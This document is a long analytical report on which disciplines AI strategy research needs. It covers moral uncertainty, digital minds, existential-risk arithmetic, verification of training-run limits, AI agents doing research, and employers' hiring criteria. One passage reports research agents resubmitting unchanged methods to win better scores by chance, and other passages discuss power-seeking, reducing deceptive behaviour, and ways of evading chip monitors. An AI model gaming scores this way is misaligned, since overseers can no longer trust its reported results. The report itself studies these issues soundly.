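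Moorhouse and MacAskill have a good argument against the 0-to-1 scale. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On that scale, the discovery should have cut the weight people gave the view without a limit to less than a billionth of what it was, yet a larger universe seems no reason to ignore a view on which size matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible to equalise how widely each view's values are spread, or to compare views in pairs. Both methods give the view without a limit more influence, but when they tested the methods on a choice between a cautious and a risky option, the first slightly favoured caution and the second strongly favoured risk. Strategists therefore have no agreed procedure for handling moral uncertainty. It may be more practical to look for compromises that do well on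 several views, since these depend less on the choice of scale.

### Digital minds

Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a compromise of this kind in their 2021 chapter, Sharing the World with Digital Minds. Digital minds are AI systems or simulated brains that might have experiences or interests of their own. Shulman and Bostrom argued that some could be "super-beneficiaries", which gain much more well-being from the same resources than humans do, for instance because they cost little to run and think very fast. Anyone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would give them all resources. But the total would be almost as high if digital minds received 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Because digital minds would also have made the economy enormously richer, humans might find this outcome at least 90% as good as keeping everything.

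Strategy for digital minds depends on their moral status, and there are risks in giving them either too few rights or too many. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people may own digital minds like any other software and treat them much worse than they should. They also worry that digital minds with full voting rights could multiply until they controlled society, which would be a disaster if human values have a special importance.

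Bostrom and Shulman moved from theory to advice in Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society, circulated in 2022. They recommended that large AI developers appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds and store enough information about their most advanced systems to restore them later. In 2024 Robert Long, who had researched digital minds at FHI, and the philosopher Jeff Sebo led the report Taking AI Welfare Seriously, which urged companies to assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency. Kyle Fish, one of its co-authors, joined the AI company Anthropic that year to work on the welfare of its models. During 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare and let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. It also promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its publicly released models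 for as long as the company exists. AI companies have also hired philosophers for other work.

The promise closely matches what Bostrom and Shulman had proposed, and Long's career connects FHI to the later report, so the papers probably had some influence. This does not prove that they caused the policy. Chatbots became much more convincing in the same years, which would have made some people ask about their welfare anyway. Not everyone in the industry agreed with the concern. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious. The philosophers mainly contributed by raising the question before companies faced it. To find out whether a particular model has experiences, researchers also need theories of consciousness from neuroscience and methods for studying the model's internal workings.

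### Fair principles and the authority to decide

Political philosophers tend to doubt that finding the best moral theory is the right task. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in his 2020 paper Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment that people will go on disagreeing about morality. Whoever built one contested theory into powerful AI systems would be imposing it on everyone else, even if the theory were true. Gabriel therefore looked for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. These might come from widely supported ideas such as human rights, from voting, or from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their position in it.

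Gabriel and colleagues at DeepMind later tested the veil of ignorance in five studies with 2,508 participants, who chose a principle for an AI assistant that helped members of a group. People who did not know whether they would be well or badly off were more likely to choose the principle that put the worst-off first. The method can therefore produce a measurable result, but choosing a principle for an assistant in a game is very different from choosing how to distribute power between countries.

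Seth Lazar, another political philosopher, is more concerned with who holds power. He argues that people who use AI to govern others have to justify what they use that power for, how they exercise it, and their right to hold it. A company might use AI to settle disputes between its users with perfect accuracy and still have no right to decide them.

The difference shows in how to divide the resources of space. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider giving them to whoever arrives first or dividing them equally among everyone alive, and point out that either result would be a catastrophe on some moral views. Lazar's approach starts with who has the right to make the rule, and a good result would not excuse a small group for imposing its rule on everyone else. MacAskill comes partway towards this position, since he wants society to reach "viatopia", a state in which many moral views can thrive and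 people make major decisions by careful reflection. But he defines viatopia as a state from which society can guide itself to near-best outcomes, so on his definition fair procedures matter because of the outcomes they lead to.

Political philosophy cannot entirely replace moral theory, because someone has to decide whose agreement counts. Animals and future people can't vote, and digital minds can't unless someone has already given them the right. Gabriel and Lazar's questions apply more directly to decisions that governments and companies face now. Answering them also requires knowledge of courts, elections and international bodies, which researchers don't learn from work on population ethics.

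### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad grants longtermists most of their moral assumptions but criticises their calculations. In *High risk, low reward*, he assumes that each century of human existence has a value *v* and that the risk of extinction in each century is a constant *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals only four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century, and almost a thousand at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, so eliminating this century's risk gains one century's worth of value, however high the risk was.

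Many longtermists believe that existential risk is high and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. These beliefs conflict on Thorstad's model, because people who survive one dangerous century will probably die in another soon afterwards. The conflict gets worse if each century is more valuable than the last. If value grows linearly, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, but fifty times as much as the present century when it is 0.2%.

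*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) identifies a related problem in a well-known claim by Bostrom. Bostrom argued that if Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the chance of surviving another billion years rises by that amount. If that chance starts near zero, the increase would require keeping the risk of extinction below two in a million in each of ten million centuries. The reduction sounds tiny, but it is far more than one generation could achieve.

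Longtermists can avoid both problems if humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is weak. Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *x-risk agnosticism* that nobody needs to prove it, because a moderate probability is enough. A simple calculation shows why this reply is strong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk will drop from 20% to 0.01% after this century. Removing this century's risk would then gain 2,000 centuries' worth of value if the drop happens, or about 200 on average, compared with one in Thorstad's simple model. Thorstad has answered that even a moderate probability for such a strong claim needs a detailed argument. The dispute is now about how likely lasting safety is, and knowledge of space settlement or weapons control should help more with that than moral theory.

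The objection is weaker against the comparison in Better Futures, because the chance of surviving later centuries multiplies both gains equally and so drops out of the ratio. But if humanity will probably last only a few more centuries, it has little time to reach the vast futures that make *F* look so low, and the near-term benefits that the model leaves out matter more.

### Shared moral assumptions

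A more general criticism is that people in the field are too alike. One Forethought researcher said that colleagues tend to think in terms of welfare, and to model many things with something like utility functions, which give each outcome a number, more than they think in terms of virtue, rights or relationships. The researcher also recalled that many of them knew more about analytic philosophy or economic modelling than about history, physics or practical policy work, but warned that this description was quick and incomplete. A colleague agreed that staff thought in terms of welfare by default, but said that they often did not endorse this on reflection and that some had trained in history or computer science. This only partly answers the criticism, because a habit of thought can influence which questions people study even if they would reject it when asked.

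In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how the present world looks terrible from religious, conservative, environmentalist and socialist perspectives, among others. Their technical argument, however, covers only views that can rank any two gambles and that obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which excludes anyone who thinks some futures are too different to compare. All three views in their example of moral uncertainty are forms of utilitarianism, and the example leaves out traditions that begin from people's roles and relationships, such as Confucian ethics. MacAskill replies that his series does not require consequentialism, the theory that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, because people who believe in rights and special obligations can still care how the future goes. That is true, but it does not tell them how much weight to give a ratio of 36 when acting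 on it would violate a right.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* takes a different view, citing the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. If so, any ranking of distant futures relies on knowledge that nobody has. MacAskill accepts that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, which is why he prefers to keep options open. His caution fits his practical advice better than it fits his numbers, because a figure of 10% compares likely futures with a best one that nobody can describe. Such fractions can also mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren but could still be wonderful to live in.

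Utility functions can also distort predictions about AI systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will disempower humanity must show that the systems' other values would be too weak to stop them. Thorstad doubts that they would be too weak, partly because the chatbot GPT-4o told him that it would not give people tumours to speed up cancer research. His distinction is more convincing than this test, since a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how it would act with real power.

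The Forethought researcher wanted the organisation to include more people who start from different frameworks. Another participant mostly agreed but expected that hiring people with very different basic assumptions and ways of thinking would be frustrating and unproductive, and suggested inviting them for a week instead.

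## What technical and other specialist knowledge contributes

Moral philosophers can help decide what an agreement on AI should achieve, but other people have to make it work. Suppose several states promised not to train any AI model above a certain size. Each would want to know whether the others were keeping the promise, and checking that would take expertise from more than one profession.

### Verifying a limit on large training runs

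Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examined these chips as a means of governing AI. Its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, GovAI, a legal institute, a school of government and several universities. Chips are easier to track than algorithms, partly because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory.

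*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, splits verification into steps. In this scheme, each state declares which large groups of chips it owns and what it uses them for. A verifier then checks the four numbered claims in the table. The other rows come before or after verification, and Baker and colleagues mostly leave them to other researchers. They do not sort the steps by profession, so the last column is this report's judgement, based on the work involved.

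| Step | Work involved | Knowledge it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | Decide what to limit, at what level, and how to count it | Conceptual analysis, machine learning, law |
| Bring states in | Win over every country that hosts large data centres | Diplomacy, international relations |
| 1.A: declarations are accurate | Confirm that the chips ran the reported training, for instance by repeating part of it | Machine learning, computer security |
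| 1.B: declared runs obey the rule | Calculate or test the relevant properties of the model | Machine learning |
| 2.A: known data centres do nothing undeclared | Compare the chips' measured activity with the declared work | Chip engineering, machine learning, security |
| 2.B: there are no hidden data centres | Follow chip sales, study satellite images, gather intelligence | Supply-chain expertise, intelligence analysis |
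| Respond to violations | Ask for explanations, inspect, impose sanctions | Law, diplomacy |

The four claims cover every form of non-compliance. A state can misreport a declared run, honestly report one that broke the rule, or carry out an undeclared run in a known or hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues adapted the scheme from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, and changed it until the four claims together logically guaranteed compliance.

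This conceptual analysis has practical consequences. A state that wants to cheat will choose the step where the verifier is weakest. If the verifier would detect violations at three of the steps 90% of the time, but would find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the system catches a determined cheat about 30% of the time, however much engineers improve the other three steps. Adding independent methods to the weak step helps. Two such methods that each miss half of all hidden sites would together miss only a quarter.

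Engineers have since worked on parts of the problem under the same labels. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records data entering and leaving a group of chips, and lists subgoals 1A and 2A as its targets. Flynn hoped clarification would help specialists in roughly this way. But the people who clarified this question had already published on AI hardware and verification, and they checked their findings in 18 interviews with experts in fields from computer security to international relations. The case is evidence for the value of combining conceptual skill with technical knowledge, but it gives little reason to think that a philosopher without that knowledge could have drawn the same distinctions.

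The arithmetic of a training run shows how closely the legal and technical steps depend on each other. The total computation is roughly *N* × *r* × *t*, where *N* is the number of chips, *r* the useful operations each performs per second, and *t* the time in seconds. If *r* is 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, a 90-day run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs about 3,200 chips and one of 10<sup>26</sup> needs about 32,000. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. So satellite monitoring looks sufficient to enforce a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not one of 10<sup>25</sup>.

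Even the higher limit has a gap, because 10,000 chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days. Satellites can only reveal a site's size, which determines how fast it computes, but the treaty limits the total number of operations. Its drafters would have to restrict the speed of unmonitored sites as well, and a lawyer is unlikely to see this without an engineer's help.

Other ways of finding hidden chips also have limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings housing just 15% of the total. That project looked for large sites, so a full search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still conclude that detecting hidden capacity will be the first task to fail as dangerous models need fewer chips.

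Verifiers could miss a large training run even in a data centre they know about. If sensors estimate the activity of a site with 100,000 chips to within 5%, the margin of error equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could complete a run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. Verifiers would also like to tell from a chip's power use whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a program that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only in data centres whose operators were not trying to disguise anything. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a similar program reached 97% on families of models it had not seen before. The paper points out that such programs learn to recognise only the tricks their designers thought of. It proposes recording what permitted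 work looks like and flagging everything else, but this fails if the operator tampers with the recording. A security specialist would ask how a dishonest operator could fool the program before relying on the 97% figure, which a statistician might accept.

Using imperfect sensors also requires diplomatic judgment. At 97% accuracy, a thousand checks produce about thirty mistakes, and the verifier has to decide whether to ask for an explanation, demand an inspection or impose a penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to prevent violations at monitored sites because, as a last resort, they can cut the power. That may be technically true, but the two researchers deliberately leave law, trade and sovereignty out of their analysis. A nuclear-armed state might never give foreign inspectors access to the power switch, and a former arms inspector would probably know more about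 that than any chip designer.

### Technical AI governance as a research programme

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) try to turn such questions into an agenda. They argue that technical work can help identify where intervention is needed, judge whether a proposed measure would work, and design ways to enforce or encourage compliance. For a limit on training runs, this could mean measuring which models are dangerous, estimating how much the limit would slow their development, and building sensors to monitor compliance.

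Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues wrote their catalogue of problems for technical researchers and their funders. An engineer can therefore start on a defined problem without first deciding what humanity should want from AI. The catalogue is less useful to someone who doubts that limiting training is a good idea, because better sensors would not resolve that doubt.

Computer scientists and policy scholars need each other's knowledge but often fail to share it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, complains that computer scientists treat the governance of AI in use as a problem to solve in code, while policy scholars treat the technology as a black box. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI systems after release and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that was running the system itself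 and wanted to cheat. A policymaker who knew only that the technology was in commercial use might wrongly conclude that most of the tools are ready. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement; a second rater scored seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

### The trouble with training compute

A limit on size makes step 1.B easy, since the verifier can calculate the total computation from the declared model and data. A rule against dangerous models would need tests of what each model can do, which researchers are still developing. The size limit is based on the assumption that a model trained with more computation is more capable and therefore riskier. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations relies on this assumption, as did the 10<sup>26</sup> reporting threshold in an American executive order that the government later revoked.

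OpenAI's models fitted the assumption for years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes each earlier GPT release as roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and had applied it to a smaller model.

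A threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered the older model and exempted its more capable successor. Counting post-training would not have helped, because Epoch AI's comparison already included it. The thresholds also exclude the computation a model uses after its release. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations might match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. Computer scientists had warned of this weakness before GPT-5 appeared. Ansari cites Sara Hooker, who argued that compute thresholds are short-sighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable.

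The GPT-5 case is a serious counterexample if the threshold is meant to rank models by danger, but it hardly matters if the aim is to identify the few companies rich enough to build the most advanced models, since GPT-4.5 would already have brought OpenAI under the rule. The reversal may also have been temporary, because Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again. The estimates do not show that GPT-5 fell outside any actual law, because both models may have exceeded 10<sup>25</sup>.

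Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger because people understand the dangers too poorly to write a rule about them directly. They expect this measure to become insufficient. Discovering that it was failing took technical knowledge, but choosing a replacement requires someone to say what danger the rule was meant to prevent.

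### Social scientists and research with people

Half of the verification methods that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people rather than devices: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and using national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation, how loyal they are, and whether they can lie convincingly. Psychologists, sociologists and historians of espionage are suited to studying these questions.

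In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) investigated how studies with human participants fit into research on AI safety and ethics. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI together with the people who use it ("sociotechnical research"), 25 worked on governance and 10 on normative questions. Survey respondents reported how often they ran such studies, how useful they would find them, and what stood in the way.

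In all the groups compared, researchers valued studies with people more than they practised them. Respondents rated these studies against automated methods for four risks, including the erosion of skills and human extinction. Sociotechnical researchers preferred human studies by an estimated 0.74 points. The preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers, and a further 0.33 points weaker for future harms. If these effects simply add up, technical researchers would see almost no advantage in human studies for a severe but distant risk such as extinction, the kind of risk that much long-run strategy research addresses. Technical researchers also collaborated with other disciplines less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers.

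Some of the reluctance to run studies with people is reasonable. Interviewees criticised existing experiments as badly controlled, and developers update models faster than researchers can recruit participants. One interviewee had planned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. But there was also prejudice, and one technical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss studies with people as "woman" research.

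The survey measures opinions about methods, so it does not show that teams with social scientists do better work. Bo and colleagues, who all do human research themselves, recruited mainly through one conference. Most respondents were academics, and those who agreed to an interview probably already liked human research. The normative group was too small to compare statistically, so the survey cannot reliably show how philosophers differ from the other respondents.

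Bo and colleagues give better evidence for the value of social science. Computer scientists spent years building tools that explain an AI system's decisions, assuming that explanations would help people work with it. When researchers tested this on users, they found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. More engineering would not have revealed the mistake. Engineering could also miss a flaw in an alarm system for AI inspectors, who might stop paying attention after many false alarms.

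### AI agents as researchers

If AI systems can do much of the technical work themselves, a technical background may become less valuable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

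The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

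The agents failed even though their early ideas resembled the original authors'. They tested the ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, gave them up too soon and settled for something less ambitious. One planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

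In one project the agent had to find a signal that a model's input data had changed in kind. After several signals from inside the model failed, it concluded that no internal signal could work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Anyone trained in logic, including a philosopher, could have caught that error. But Nguyen needed knowledge of the field to see that the paper largely repeated published work.

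Two cases show very little about how often agents fail. If agents wrote an acceptable paper 30% of the time, the median guess in the survey before the experiment, two independent attempts would both fail about half the time. At 95% confidence, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. We learn more from the low scores and detailed logs than from the count of failures, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways. However, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own favoured approach to each question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. The result describes the agents of mid-2026, and the team plans to test newer models.

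Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reached a more favourable result with the same model in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents tried to train small AI models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so raising a model from 40% to 70% counted as one half. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement.

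For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while researchers were paid $150 an hour.

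The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted each idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' best result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If measurement error is normally distributed, the top score among 150 equally good methods is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above their true quality, compared with about one for the top score among four. But the improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen, so luck cannot explain all of them.

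Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model does not explain the contrast. A likelier reason is that Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves whether a result was good enough. People had chosen which behaviours to study, defined them and built the tests. They had to decide, for example, that flattery means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. They also had to protect the score from cheating. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better result by chance.

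If this explanation is right, engineering labour will become less scarce, and so will the ability to find methods once someone has chosen a measure of success. Choosing the measure and telling real results from superficial ones will become relatively more valuable. That favours people with research taste and conceptual skill, but they will still need technical knowledge. For example, a generalist with a team of AI agents could run many experiments on how to monitor chips without noticing that every experiment assumed an honest operator.

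Neither study tested strategy research or philosophy, where a reliable score is even harder to find. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that agents doing AI safety research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Much of that research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, many of which are hard to supervise. An AI-written argument about how to divide the resources of space would carry the same risk. Strategy researchers already struggle to check one another's conclusions, and agents could give them many more to check.

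## What employers ask for and whom they hire

A few employers in AI strategy hire largely for judgement about what to study, and they describe that judgement in their job adverts from 2025 and 2026.

### Forethought's criteria

Forethought's advert *(Senior) Research Fellow*, which closed in November 2025, offered posts at two levels. Senior fellows lead their own research, typically on subjects that have no established methods yet. Forethought wanted them to have their own views about which questions matter most and a strong record of original research, particularly on poorly understood questions that cross disciplines. They also needed to be able to make steady progress with little guidance, because often nobody else has thought about the question for longer than they have.

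Forethought's research fellows may be earlier in their careers or moving from another field. They spend between a fifth and half of their time exploring their own ideas and the rest working with senior colleagues. Applicants had to be "strong at quantitative and conceptual reasoning" and to have worked intensely on a project and done it well, most likely in research. Forethought asked for clear writing from both groups.

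The advert mentions no degree or discipline. The posts are not junior, since research fellows in the UK would normally earn £80,000 to £105,000 and senior fellows £130,000 to £150,000. "Conceptual reasoning" is the closest the advert comes to describing a philosopher, and the same phrase also covers quantitative reasoning, which a physicist or an economist could claim more easily than most philosophers could.

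Forethought's careers page lists its staff's backgrounds as computer science, history, economics, physics, philosophy and mathematics, without giving numbers for each. According to the page, Forethought would also like to hire technical people who think about how future AI models might be built. One of its researchers wanted more applicants with expertise in law, law and economics, physics, political science and machine learning, and worried that the culture might become too insular, though this was not much of a problem yet. The same researcher thought the organization had a greater shortage of people with definite, well-defended opinions about what matters than of people to write up existing ideas.

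A researcher who wants more lawyers is describing whom to hire next. A team of five philosophers may gain more from its first lawyer than from a sixth philosopher, even if philosophers are better at most of the team's work. The researcher's list is therefore weak evidence about which training is best in general, but it is useful to a lawyer deciding whether to apply.

### Other employers

In its 2026 advert for the *Research Fellow* post, GovAI sets no strict educational requirement but asks for established expertise in a field relevant to AI governance, a research proposal and a convincing account of how the research would make a difference. It especially welcomes deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity or US policy. Past fellows had experience in computer science, political science, public policy, economics, philosophy and law. For the *Research Scholar* post, a one-year visiting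 position, GovAI asks only for "some expertise" in a relevant field.

RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) advert requires applicants at the lower of its two levels to have a relevant PhD, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. They must also understand AI systems and computing hardware well enough to discuss their security risks.

The AI Security Institute, the UK government's main body for studying the risks of advanced AI, has a team that briefs officials on where the technology is heading. Its *Research Scientist* (2025) advert for that team describes a "T-shaped" profile, with broad knowledge of advanced AI and deep expertise in one topic or method. The institute also asks for a record of choosing good approaches to underspecified questions, which is close to what Flynn meant by disentanglement.

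The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to spend over a billion dollars in 2026 on risks from AI and biotechnology. Its *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* advert covers macrostrategy. One post involves deciding how promising a project must be to deserve funding, a choice that could redirect billions of dollars. Another involves studying which physical technologies an intelligence explosion might produce, for example whether AI could speed up nanotechnology and which rare metals might limit advanced manufacturing.

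| Employer | Formal qualification | Knowledge and skills |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, research fellow | None listed | Conceptual and quantitative reasoning, developing views on what matters |
| GovAI, research fellow | No strict requirement | Established expertise in a relevant field, research proposal |
| RAND, policy resident | PhD, or a lower degree with 3 to 5 years' experience | Technical literacy; background in ethics, law or philosophy preferred |
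| AI Security Institute, research scientist | None listed | Broad knowledge of AI, one deep specialism, data skills |
| Coefficient Giving, strategy researcher | None listed | Broad and fairly deep grasp of AI strategy, quick estimates across disciplines |

RAND is the only employer in the table that mentions philosophy as a desirable background, and its preference also covers anyone who can show that they reason rigorously about normative questions. But its examples of relevant degree fields are public policy, economics, international relations, political science and law "or similar", so a philosophy PhD would count only if the recruiter considered philosophy similar. RAND's advert for a more technical role, *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, lists twelve fields, from engineering and physics to China studies, and also leaves out philosophy.

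Formal requirements seem to depend more on the type of institution than on the difficulty of the research questions. CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, asks for a graduate degree or five years' experience in its *Research Fellow Applications*. The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk* advert requires a PhD or equivalent and offers £39,424 to £58,265 a year. Forethought pays research fellows about twice as much and requires no degree. Universities and large research organisations fit staff into grades, and a degree is an easy way to assign one, whereas small non-profits can read an applicant's work instead.

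Even employers who value conceptual skill are wary of people who want to do only conceptual work. Coefficient Giving looks for a practical attitude to research and discourages applicants who are committed to an "exclusively conceptual/theoretical" agenda. It also prefers people who will inform its decisions privately over those who want to build a public reputation. The AI Security Institute wants research that directly affects policy rather than new ideas that would mainly interest academics. A philosopher who likes to spend a year on one conceptual question might do excellent work and still be unhappy at either organization.

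Coefficient Giving's requirements also change with the job. It values general reasoning for broad questions and specific experience for dealing with particular institutions. In its advert *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, it asks grantmakers for critical thinking, good judgement and ease with probabilities, but says they need not be able to replicate a technical paper. Its field-building team suits generalists. Its AI governance team is particularly interested in people who have worked in policy or at a leading AI company, or who have a technical background, and its China specialist must be fluent in Mandarin.

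### What adverts are evidence of

A job advert shows what an employer believes makes a good researcher. These beliefs have some basis, because employers see how earlier hires turned out and bear the consequences of bad ones. But employers learn slowly when it takes decades to find out whether strategy research was right. They may also recognise good reasoning most easily in the form they were taught. For example, models may impress an economist and distinctions may impress a philosopher, and each will then hire people who confirm their view of good work.

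The backgrounds of the people hired do not show which backgrounds suit the work, partly because job adverts rarely come with figures for applicants. Suppose an institute hires four of 200 philosophers who apply and two of 20 physicists. It has hired more philosophers, but the physicists' success rate was 10% and the philosophers' was 2%. Even these rates would show only how often applicants from each discipline passed the institute's tests, and nobody has published a comparison of how well the successful applicants then performed.

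GovAI's tests are fairly independent of subject. After a written application, candidates take an abstract reasoning assessment and do one or two paid pieces of trial work. Those who get that far also write a detailed plan for their first two years, and GovAI then holds two interviews and checks references. This process resembles the written test that a reader proposed to Flynn in 2017, and it lets someone without a record show ability. GovAI could check whether the tests predict good work by keeping the scores and later having outsiders who haven't seen them rate the fellows' research.

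Personal contacts also matter a great deal. MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that the strongest evidence in a candidate's favour was having worked with them directly or hearing praise from a trusted colleague. General academic references helped little, because professors praise nearly all their students. Forethought offered £10,000 to anyone who recommended a successful senior candidate it would not otherwise have found, and GovAI calls recommendations from its network one of its best sources of candidates. Hiring through contacts saves a small employer time, but people tend to know others with similar training, so an organisation whose first researchers were philosophers could keep hiring philosophers even if it had no preference for them.

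### 80,000 Hours' advice on macrostrategy

In its career guide to macrostrategy, 80,000 Hours gives traits much more weight than academic background. It recommends the work to people who have research taste, can reach reasonable conclusions on messy questions and enjoy abstract work even when they cannot check the results. They should also write well, notice their own uncertainty and understand AI. Skill in forecasting or quantitative analysis helps with some questions but is not always essential. Deep knowledge of a relevant discipline, such as philosophy, economics, physics, mathematics, international relations, politics, history or AI, could also help.

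The list is broad enough to exclude very few people with a serious education. It does imply that mastering one subject has some value, so the guide is not simply recommending pure generalists. The guide does not explain whether the benefit comes from the subject's content or from practice in doing difficult research, which would matter to a student choosing between philosophy and physics.

For people who want to do macrostrategy at a university, the guide suggests that a philosophy PhD "might be" the easiest route. Its reason is that students need a supervisor who will tolerate unusual topics, and philosophy departments tend to be more flexible about them. This would hold even if philosophy taught nothing useful for strategy. 80,000 Hours also thinks that academia is usually not the most effective place for the work, because researchers there get less relevant feedback and have fewer ways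 to influence decisions.

Jobs elsewhere are scarce, and the few teams are small and very selective. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests spending 10 or 20 hours on one small research question before committing to the career. It also suggests trying AI governance or technical safety research first, since these offer more concrete topics and better feedback. Someone who starts there will gain specialist knowledge even if they later become a generalist.

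### Surveys of talent needs

The surveys cover AI safety and governance in general more than macrostrategy, which employs too few people to survey separately. For *Survey results* (2025), two 80,000 Hours staff members asked 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI about their hiring. The leaders found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. One to three years of general policy experience seemed to be enough for policy posts. Several respondents thought that a short course or fellowship could teach a talented person enough about AI for work other than technical research.

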